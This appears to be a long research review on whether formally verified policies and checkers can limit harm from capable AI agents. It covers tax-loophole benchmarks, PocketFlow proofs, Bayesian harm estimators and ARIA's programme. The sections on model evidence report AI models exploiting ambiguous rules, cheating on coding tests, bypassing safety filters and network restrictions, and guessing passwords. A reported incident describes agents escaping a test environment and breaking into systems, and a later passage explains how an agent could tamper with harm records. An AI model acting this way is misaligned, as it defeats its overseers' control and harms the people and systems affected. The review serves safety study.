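A company can publish its rules and still keep secret which traces its staff will review. If staff review a random 5 per cent and an agent uses a gap 20 times, they have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance. Knowing the percentage does not help the agent predict which traces they will pick, and the company can make a new random selection every day. But staff who review completed traces cannot stop the first misuse, so this works best where the company can reverse the harm.

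## What AI systems have done when given rules to follow

Whether it is safe to show an agent its rules depends partly on what AI systems do with rules they have seen. Researchers have tested this with tax law, ambiguous instructions and customer-service policies. The results help show whether models can find gaps in the rules, whether they use them without being asked, and whether either tendency grows with capability. Evidence on one of these points is easily mistaken for evidence on another. For example, a model might invent a tax shelter on request but never use one on its own initiative, or it might readily use obvious gaps despite being poor at finding hidden ones.

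### Inventing tax strategies

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) introduces Shelter Check, a benchmark built from 36 known American strategies for reducing tax, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The public descriptions leave out the details that would let others copy the strategies, so tax experts spent at least nine hours reconstructing each one.

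In one test, the researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked a model to supply it. The best models supplied an equivalent step slightly more than half the time. In a harder test, the researchers gave two older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the relevant laws, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but none of the steps. An expert graded the results, giving full marks only to strategies that worked under the laws supplied, met the goal and made basic economic sense. Eleven of o1-preview's 36 strategies earned full marks, as did seven of Claude's.

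One of o1-preview's eleven tax strategies was apparently new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing like it. As far as they know, no language model had invented a tax strategy before. But in an article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, they called it "probably a loser in court" and thought it posed little danger to the Treasury. This is compatible with the expert's assessment, because the expert graded the strategy on the laws in the prompt, whereas a court can also apply doctrines such as economic substance. A formal checker applies only its rules, so it would permit a plan of this kind.

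The models were much worse at recognising strategies that fail. For each of the 36 strategies, the researchers wrote a faulty step that would make the strategy fail. They then asked four models whether the resulting strategy was viable, meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable legal basis for it.

| Model | Working strategies judged viable | Ruined strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
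| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

An expert would have rejected every ruined strategy. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had reworded the faulty steps until the three strongest models stopped calling any ruined strategy legally correct.

This weakness matters a lot in tax, where someone has to pay an expert to pick out the few workable strategies. It would matter less to an agent under a formal policy. An agent that knows the rules and the relevant facts can compute whether the checker would permit a plan, without guessing how a court might read the rules.

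### Searching formal tax rules

A program can search formal rules without a language model. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected tax and company laws into logic rules. Their planner then searched for ways a multinational could organise its subsidiaries and its rights to a patent.

The planner compared structures that earned the same revenue in the same four countries. Their profits after tax fell into distinct groups, though they should have been nearly equal if tax law treated the structures alike. In the most profitable group, the plans applied two provisions of Dutch tax law about 2.9 times each on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. An overused provision suggests where lawmakers could look, even before anyone has worked out the whole scheme.

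The winning plans contained the main elements of a well-known arrangement that companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. But Fratrič and colleagues had chosen the example with this arrangement in mind, so the planner rediscovered a known loophole in a small set of relevant laws rather than finding an unknown one among thousands of irrelevant provisions. The researchers also found that even the larger language models could not translate laws into formal rules well enough, which was the main obstacle to using the method more widely. An action policy is already formal, so this obstacle would not prevent a planner from searching it for loopholes.

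Fratrič and colleagues also had a program learn a rule for recognising the avoidance plans. About 17 per cent of the plans it flagged were not avoidance, and it seems to have missed about a third of the plans that were. The second figure is an estimate from the paper's combined accuracy score, which makes sense only if the labels on two of the paper's other measures were swapped. The team advises lawmakers to target only the most serious avoidance, because a broader restriction based on imperfect simulations would also catch legitimate plans.

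### Planted flaws in legislation

Tax strategies are easier to search for because they have an obvious goal. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested whether models could find flaws in legislation without being told what someone might gain from them. It defines a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption immediately, without needing a court case first, and takes weeks or months to fix.

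The main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 the deputy prime minister and others were found to hold a second citizenship. The resulting crisis lasted about 18 months and threatened the government's majority. Nobody had changed the rule, but its effect depended on other countries' citizenship laws, which Australia's parliament did not control.

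In one test, volunteer lawyers slightly altered real legislation in ways that would seriously damage how it worked. In one case, new definitions that looked unremarkable removed a range of conduct from the law's prohibitions. The models received both versions and had to identify the flaw and explain why it mattered.

The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and the lowest score was 1.85 per cent. The margin of error on the best score was plus or minus 13.5 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. Sadler and Sherburn thought legal experts would score far higher, but they give no expert scores for comparison. Models got no credit for finding real flaws that the lawyers had not planted.

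An agent at work is in a situation more like Shelter Check, because it knows what its user wants and can look for permitted steps that achieve it. The low scores on planted flaws are therefore only mildly reassuring. The tests show that models could find some gaps by 2025, but all the models tested are more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger and may find more.

### Who searches first

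Anyone who can search rules for gaps can use the results to close them or to exploit them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) proposed in *Shelter Check* that lawmakers, judges and tax officials search their drafts for gaps before the drafts take effect. Such a search might have exposed the problem with a 1974 IRS ruling before it took effect. The ruling seemed unfavourable to taxpayers, but the accounting firm PwC later built a tax strategy on it, and the IRS revoked it in 2006 after the strategy came to light.

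Whoever drafts a new rule has a large advantage in such a search. Suppose there are 100,000 existing legal authorities, such as statutes and rulings, and each loophole combines two of them. Checking one new authority against the rest takes 100,000 comparisons. Searching all the existing pairs takes

> 100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 = 4,999,950,000,

or about 50,000 times as many. An action policy is far smaller. Tether's test policy had 24 rules, which make only 276 pairs. But the airline agent's route depended on the order of its actions as well as on the rules, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of pairs. A company could still run such a search whenever it changed a rule, and have people review the strangest plans that the new version permitted.

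Blair-Stanek and colleagues feared that large accounting or law firms would build a working search tool first and use it quietly for their richest clients, and noted that such firms could more easily afford the computing power. They proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the public. This rule would not have covered the 2025 strategy, which came from a model that anyone could use.

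The researchers shared all 36 reconstructed strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to help taxpayers avoid tax. The developers of an agent's policy would face a similar choice about publishing a list of its gaps, at least until they had closed them.

### Taking advantage of ambiguous instructions

A model that can find a gap in a rule may still not use it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models would use such gaps by giving them a goal that conflicted with the user's. In one scenario, the model had to comply with the user but keep as many objects as possible, and the user then asked for "some" of them. Someone who asks for some pencils almost certainly wants more than one, but a single pencil arguably satisfies the request.

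Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. Both models had understood the request, because when asked what the user wanted, they always answered more than one object. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gave more than one. The value of the objects had little effect on how many any of the models gave, whereas a person might be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars.

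Another scenario used a card game with an ambiguous rule. A player scores one amount for a card that is diamond-shaped and white or marked with an H, and a different amount for any other card. The model's card was heart-shaped and black, with an H. Whether it met the condition depends on how one groups the words:

| Points if the condition is met, and if not | (Diamond and white) or H: condition met | Diamond and (white or H): condition not met |
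|---|---|---|
| 10, and 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 90, and 10 | 90 | 10 |

Each rule also appeared with the points reversed, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 points, while one that always chose the reading worth more points would score 90 every time. Of the three commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched readings to its own advantage most often, though far from always. In one example, it listed both readings and argued for the one worth more points. A similar test about tax rates is harder to interpret because many models judged that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay less.

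These experiments show that some models will exploit an ambiguity they recognise when given a reason to. They provide little evidence about unprompted behaviour, because the prompt included the conflicting goal. They also differ from cases where a checker enforces the rules, because a formal rule already fixes how the words are grouped and the agent cannot choose a convenient reading. The airline case is better evidence that agents exploit loopholes unprompted, since nobody had told the agent to look for them, but it is a single episode and the policy was in ordinary English.

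### Newer and more capable models

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 contain more recent evidence, although it mostly concerns cheating and breaking restrictions. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Claude Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, and slightly more often than Claude Mythos 5. While monitoring internal use of the model, Anthropic also caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out.

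Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model responses that Anthropic monitored, and they appeared to be aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a company whose agents produced a million responses a day could still see up to 100 attempts daily. A formal checker could block many of them if every relevant action passed through it. The monitoring figures do not measure how often the model produced an unwanted result while obeying every rule, which is the relevant measure for gaps in the rules.

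Some coding tasks have no honest solution, so a model can pass the tests only by cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on such tasks 37.5 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45 per cent of the time, and 37.5 per cent with the instruction. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, so here the more capable model cheated less and responded better to the instruction. Because the tasks were designed to tempt a model, these rates would be a poor estimate of cheating in ordinary work.

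The evidence on capability therefore differs between finding gaps and using them. Stronger models were generally better at finding gaps. In Shelter Check, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, clearly outperformed Llama at supplying missing steps. Later progress in reasoning has probably helped further, although these tests do not measure by how much.

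Models' willingness to use gaps shows no such steady trend. Among the Qwen models that Choi and colleagues tested, larger ones gave away fewer objects and scored more points in the card game. But a group of reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1 did not exploit the loopholes, even though most of them understood what the user wanted. Developers also change their training methods between releases, so a difference between two releases may come from the training rather than the added capability. A model could therefore be very good at finding gaps and rarely use them, but nothing guarantees this.

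### Did blocked agents look for another way?

If a checker blocks an agent's plan, the agent might give up, ask for help or look for a harmful plan that the checker allows. Because of its design, the experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is weak evidence that agents look for such plans, although Dantas and colleagues believe it shows that they do.

Sah and colleagues ran two small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the test in the airline case. They compared unsupervised agents with agents whose actions were first checked by a verifier. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, not a formal checker. In one version, the prompt included safety rules from the company's policy. If the verifier rejected an action, it returned a reason and the agent could try again,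 but after a third rejection the action was carried out anyway.

Across 2,970 runs, an audit program looked for violations such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent completed the task without any violation. The headline result was that the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, yet safe success stayed below 5 per cent in most settings. That sounds as though agents responded to being blocked by finding other ways to misbehave, until one looks at the runs without a verifier:

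| Model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy rules | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The agents' safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero when nothing blocked them. With the verifier, it was the same or slightly higher in all four settings, though most of these differences are too small to mean much. The survey's table of principal claims lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the experiment does not show a reduction.

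In most violations, the agent invented identifiers when a customer did not supply the details needed to find an account. Sah and colleagues interpret this as a way of bypassing authentication, and the survey adds that agents kept inventing new details as the verifier blocked the old ones. But the verifier was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, including these lookups, and the paper's main example of an invented identity comes from a run with no verifier. A small model filling in a required field with a placeholder explains the inventions at least as well as a search for loopholes.

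The 94 per cent figure for the verifier comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks alone. The audit found invented identifiers in about 94 per cent of the same model's retail runs. If nearly every run contained a violation, the verifier is unlikely to have stopped nearly all of them, so the two figures probably count different things. The audit's labels may also be unreliable, because the researchers checked them with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, rather than with people.

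The agent's behaviour after a rejection does not look much like a search either. More than 95 per cent of rejections were followed by an action that the verifier accepted. Only 28 runs reached a third rejection, and the verifier gave the same reason each time, which suggests that the agent was repeating itself. Letting the third attempt through would be a serious flaw in a real safeguard, but it happened too rarely to explain the results. Runs in which the only problem was a rejection succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for runs with no problems.

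Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly for the overhead of supervision, and that result is clearer. The supervised agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. The researchers also suggest a better safeguard, a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. A formal checker could enforce this exactly, as long as it also recognised identifiers the customer had supplied.

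Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as "Very Low" because it comes from one study in a narrow setting and lacks confidence intervals. This rating, the lowest on their scale, means that the true figures are likely to differ substantially from those reported. They also offer a hypothesis in which the agent is not looking for loopholes. Refusals may be rare in a model's training data, so a blocked agent may face an unfamiliar situation and make more mistakes, which lead to further unfamiliar situations. In the worst case, such errors grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could produce four times as many. No study in their survey tested this hypothesis.

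Results with stronger models are more encouraging. The survey describes Agent-C, a system that applies formal rules while a model is still writing its request to a tool and steers it towards a compliant request. On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of GPT-5's behaviour that followed the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4 to 100 per cent. GPT-5 also completed more of its tasks, 70.6 per cent instead of 66.1. Blocking unsafe actions therefore need not leave an agent stuck if the system helps it find a permitted alternative, though an agent that follows every rule could still exploit gaps in the rules.

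### The missing experiment

None of these experiments put a leading model under a formally verified policy, gave it the policy's text and measured how often it caused harm without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and described adversarial testing of the whole process, from writing the rules to enforcing them, as "systematically absent". The Tether researchers later had an AI agent try to get past their checker, but to find errors in how the checker interpreted commands, not harmful actions that the policy permitted.

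Such an experiment would need people to review the permitted traces, because the checker's records would show only compliance. It would also need to test the same model with and without the text of the policy, to separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of being capable. Experimenters could ask the model to look for gaps in some runs and give it ordinary work in others, since a model might find many gaps when asked but use none of them otherwise.

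People would have to review about 30,000 tasks, and find no case of a model using a gap in its rules, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it does so less than once in every 10,000 tasks.

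## Does a verified policy limit the harm a capable agent can do?

Without that experiment, people who disagree about verified policies have to argue from theory and related evidence. The sceptical case has four premises:

1. A policy for an open-ended domain, where nobody can list in advance everything that might happen, leaves gaps.
2. Some of those gaps contain grave harm.
3. A capable agent with a reason to look will find one of them.
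4. The checker will permit what the agent finds.

If all four are true, the policy alone does not bound the harm the agent can do. In the strict sense, a policy bounds harm at H if

> harm(τ) ≤ H for every trace τ in Permit(P).

If a policy has one gap that allows grave harm, it can't guarantee that harm stays within any modest H, even if no agent ever looks for the gap. Such a policy can still make grave harm rare, but how rare depends on what agents look for. Someone could therefore accept that a policy has dangerous gaps and still expect it to prevent most of the harm that would happen without it.

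Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) defend formal verification in *Provably safe systems* on the grounds that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose that AI systems write software together with proofs that it meets human requirements, and that computer hardware run only software that has such a proof. A proof may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check, and they mention a checker only 300 lines long. People would not have to understand or trust the AI that wrote the proof, but they would still have to get the requirements right. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to set the requirements, with help from AI.

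### Does every policy have gaps?

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that write software and revise it until it passes an evaluation. It argues that nobody can rule out two kinds of gap, which a formal proof leaves open. The "requirement gap" is between what people want and what the written requirements state, and the "model gap" is between the real world and the model of it used in the evaluation.

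In one example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test used predictable values, so the program generated them on request instead. The requirements did not include keeping the data users supplied, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of this either.

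Nobody can certify that a set of requirements is complete, partly because people often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state the general rule behind their judgement. They also discover what they want as they go along, so a company may not realise that large refunds need human approval until its agent has paid one. And nobody can examine every situation in which the software might run. An AI system trained to predict people's judgements would not solve the problem, because it could match every past judgement and still be wrong about new cases.

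This shows that nobody can be sure a policy for an open-ended domain has no gaps, but not that every such policy has some. For an agent with email, payments and a web browser, we can safely assume there are gaps, given those found in airline rules and tax codes. A policy that only lets an agent switch a lamp on and off may well have none. So one way to resist the sceptical argument is to narrow the domain.

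### The PocketFlow proof

An agent framework is the software that carries a model's requests to the tools that execute them. In *Containment Verification* (May 2026), Moon and Varshney proved a safety property of PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a procedure with no contents. The proof assumes only that this procedure returns one of four kinds of action, so it has to hold for every action the AI could request.

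The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof relies on two descriptions of the system, an abstract machine and a more detailed model of how PocketFlow handles requests. Dafny checked three things:

- The abstract machine never breaks the policy, whatever the AI requests.
- The two descriptions start in matching states.
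- Every step of the detailed model matches a step that the abstract machine could take in response to the same request.

By induction, no sequence of requests can make the detailed model break the policy, however long or clever the sequence is.

The proof covers every permitted trace, so no model, however capable, can weaken this guarantee. Moon and Varshney argue that alignment training and monitoring a model's reasoning lack this advantage, because both depend on facts about the model that nobody can formally verify.

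However, this guarantee, like FORGE's, covers only actions that pass through the checked interface, so Moon and Varshney recommend isolating the agent's computer as a second defence. The policy might also fail to express what the people who wrote it wanted.

Moon and Varshney came across an example of this while using AI to write their specifications. One of the programs they verified could do something that their template of safety properties had no field for. When the AI could see the program's code, it left the nearest field empty. The safety rule then applied to every item on an empty list, so it was always satisfied. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks meant to catch faulty specifications.

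The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the approved tools runs any command the agent types, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool. Moon and Varshney argue for narrow interfaces: "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it."

Even with a narrow interface, a more capable agent may be able to do more with the same actions. Given a folder of invoices, a weak model might summarize them, while a strong one might work out that the company is about to run out of money and mention this in an answer to an outsider. Both would comply with the policy. As with the semantic attacks on Tether, the harm would come from the meaning of what the agent writes, which Moon and Varshney's guarantee does not cover.

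Task length also limits some methods. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, and that checking every possibility is still infeasible for long tasks such as realistic software engineering. Proofs by induction, like those for PocketFlow and Tether, avoid this limit, but only for properties that each permitted step preserves.

### Stating what a program should do

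The blog post *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that if a system is proven to always meet its specification, no attacker can make it run arbitrary code, as long as the specification rules out at least one behaviour. An attacker who could run arbitrary code could produce that behaviour, which would violate the specification and contradict the proof. Defenders therefore do not have to list every method of attack, including those not yet invented.

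Suppose an internet service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could install any code on the service could make it return zero. Proving that the service meets its specification therefore rules out this attack, even though nothing in the specification is about attacks.

This argument assumes that the attacker's code would control the output. A badly designed service could run any code its users send but replace every non-positive result with the number one. It would satisfy the specification, and an attacker could still use it to send spam. A stronger specification, requiring the service to return the correct sum and do nothing else, would rule this out. Such a specification is an example of functional correctness, which roughly means that a program does what its creator intended.

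Functional correctness is a good defence for systems with a well-defined job, but it does less to limit an agent whose job is to use its own judgement. A proof could show that a shopping agent places only orders its user has approved, which would stop an attacker from placing others. But the agent could still talk the user into approving a bad order. The post concedes that people will probably give superintelligent systems so much freedom "as to defy concise specification".

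### Does the difficulty just move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that proving a system safe relative to a world model does not solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

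The talk criticized the idea that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists do not know what much of the human genome does. The criticism is fair when applied to one passage in Tegmark and Omohundro, who imagine AI design tools that refuse to produce any biological design unless it is "provably safe for humans".

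Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, suggest a more modest version of the proposal, in which DNA machines provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof needs a list of sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. Biologists would have to draw up the list, so the difficulty has indeed moved. This could still be an improvement, because they could check each sequence before anyone switched on the machine. If the machine made only approved sequences, a mistake would be less likely to let something dangerous through, but researchers would have to wait for approval before making a new vaccine.

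Hatfield-Dodds also objected that language models are far too large for anyone to prove useful things about their internal calculations. This is a good objection to proofs about the model itself, but it does not apply to proofs about a checker that assume nothing about the model, such as the PocketFlow proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models by arguing that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these explicit, so that other people can find mistakes in them. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade, even though engineers had no complete model of the world. However, a capable agent, unlike wind or traffic, might search for conditions that the model leaves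 out.

They also reply that it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model, because many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This reply is less convincing, because an agent needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses, whereas the proof requires a model that covers every plan the policy permits. The agent's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can read or check.

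### Which gaps could lead to catastrophe

Even if a policy certainly has gaps, they may all be minor. If a gap in an airline's rules costs it £60 per booking, and agents use the gap 100,000 times before anyone notices, the airline loses £6 million. That is a serious loss but not a catastrophe. More generally,

> total loss ≤ greatest loss per action × number of actions before someone intervenes.

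A verified policy usefully limits the harm an agent can do only if the greatest loss from any one action is small and does not depend on how clever the agent is. Payments can meet this condition, because a checker can enforce a spending cap exactly. Emails do not, since a single email might persuade an engineer to shut down a safety system that the agent has no permission to touch. Code is also hard to limit, because other people may copy it and run it on thousands of machines.

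A gap is therefore most dangerous when permitted actions can give an agent new powers or cause damage that spreads or cannot be undone. It is also more dangerous when many agents share the same policy. If ten thousand companies use the same standard policy, they all have the same gaps, and a method that works against one will work against the rest.

Limiting an agent's powers reduces the danger only if the limits hold. Krentsel and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into working computer systems. The agents did not use a gap in a verified policy, but an estimate of the greatest possible harm based on the powers they were supposed to have would have been far too low.

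Another approach is to protect the things an agent could use to cause a catastrophe. Tegmark and Omohundro want to secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. If a DNA synthesizer rejects requests for smallpox, it does not matter which agent asks or what gaps that agent's policy has. This is a strong reply to the sceptical argument because it does not require every company to write a perfect policy. However, every DNA synthesizer must have the protection, since an attacker needs to find only one that lacks it.

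### Finding a gap and wanting to use it

The defenders mostly accept that capable agents will find gaps, and Tegmark and Omohundro use this as an argument for proofs. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a formal theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They argue that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and that a malicious one will exploit it.

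The logic is sound for a system that someone has described completely, but failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. In principle, someone could prove a property by checking every state, but a system with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have no proof that anyone can find. The argument also covers only the properties that people have stated, so it does not address harms that no one thought to forbid.

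Tegmark and Omohundro rightly distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it. The tests of tax strategies and ambiguous instructions suggest that models are getting better at finding gaps, but that their willingness to exploit them does not rise steadily with ability.

An agent can do harm without being malicious. The user may supply the motive, for example by asking an agent to find a way around a company's refund rules. Selection can have the same effect. If a company generates a thousand versions of a program and keeps the fastest, it will tend to keep one that cheats, even if nothing in the process was meant to cheat. Krentsel and colleagues define reward hacking as selecting a program because it benefits from a gap.

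Ordinary tasks probably give agents more reason to use small gaps in a policy than catastrophic ones, since causing mass harm rarely helps complete such tasks. But this is only a tendency. According to the statement that Krentsel and colleagues quote, the agents that broke into working computer systems in July were trying to cheat on a test.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to remove part of an agent's motive to look for tricks. An agent pursuing an unlimited reward can always gain from one more trick, so they require that it be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, after which the agent gains nothing by pushing further. This helps with the specification, but the agent may still have an unlimited incentive to do its main task better. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable when an AI system is very good at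 optimization.

The sceptical argument concludes only that the *policy alone* does not bound harm, so it holds even if a well-intentioned agent would not use a dangerous gap. If an agent is safe because it has good intentions, the company again has to establish what its intentions are, and avoiding that was the main attraction of a checker.

### A checker that estimates harm

By definition, a checker that applies only the formal rules will permit any trace in a gap, so the sceptical argument is strong here unless the checker does something more. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, analysed a checker that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Their approach does not require a complete written safety rule, but it does need a source of data about harm, which they leave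 to future work.

A committee of wise people illustrates the idea. Each member has a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging their predictions of harm could be dangerous, because the member who is right may be in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest prediction, it will never underestimate the danger.

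Real theories are not equally plausible, so the checker gives each theory θ a probability based on the data D:

> P(θ | D) is proportional to P(θ) × P(D | θ).

The checker then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Finally, it takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

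| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 4.4 per cent. A checker that uses this average and blocks anything above 5 per cent would allow the action. If α is 0.04, the cautious checker keeps all three theories, uses the figure of 40 per cent and blocks the action. If α is 0.2, it drops theory C, uses the figure of 1 per cent and allows the action, which would be a serious mistake if C were true.

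Bengio and colleagues prove how small α has to be. If

> α < δ × (the probability that the true theory had before any data),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the checker's estimate never falls below the true chance of harm at any point in the run. The theorem allows the agent's earlier choices to affect later data, as they would in practice.

The guarantee requires more caution when there are many possible theories. Suppose there are a million, all equally likely at first, and the user wants 99 per cent confidence. Then α has to be below one in a hundred million. The checker must keep almost every theory that the evidence has not practically ruled out, so a single implausible theory that predicts disaster can block a harmless action. If the true theory is not among the million, the theorem does not apply.

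Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation in which an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times. The agent learned about the rewards as it went, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. Over 10,000 runs, cautious settings of the checker prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned very little. Permissive settings allowed frequent explosions. Settings in the middle performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The simulation supports the theorem but gives little reason to think the method is useful yet.

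A limit on the risk of each action has to be very low to keep the total risk of a long run low, as with Ray's fallible judges. Keeping the risk for a run of 25 actions to 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.04 per cent per action.

An agent that can tamper with the records of harm creates a further problem. While the records are accurate, a theory that predicts when harm *occurs* and one that predicts when someone *records* it make identical predictions, so no amount of such data can tell them apart. If an agent then disables the recording system, the new data will favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial defence. With a small enough α, the checker will probably keep both theories until the records first fail, so if the true theory counts tampering as harm, the checker can block the first attempt.

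The problems they leave open include how to limit excessive caution, how to calculate the probabilities quickly enough, and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a program can estimate. They also ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". A checker that estimates harm could block some actions that the formal rules permit, but the estimator might have gaps of its own.

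In some systems, the checker does not have to predict the distant future. The main controller of a power grid, for example, might work alongside a simpler backup controller. Before each action, the checker only has to establish that the backup could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. This is much easier than proving that the main controller will be safe for a year, but it requires a safe state to return to, and no such state exists once an agent has emailed a secret to a competitor.

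### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

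In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably appear anyway. ARIA decided to put more effort into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

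Nora Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA changed course partly because AI was getting better at the tasks that verification needs, not because it had concluded that proofs had failed. Its programme no longer depends on getting the world to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. A verified firewall protects a power grid from any attacker, including an agent that has found a gap in its own policy, so the new plan focuses less on closing such gaps than on limiting the damage they allow.

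Ammann also agrees with the sceptics about where mistakes are likely to remain, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People must understand and check these parts carefully, so the programme is funding tools to help them. Some would show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and others would help them work out what they want in the first place.

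### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute disappears once people specify which harm they mean. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept that a world model can be wrong, and Hatfield-Dodds wants to use formal verification alongside other methods. Both sides can agree that a checker can reliably keep an agent inside a folder, and that this does not make the agent harmless.

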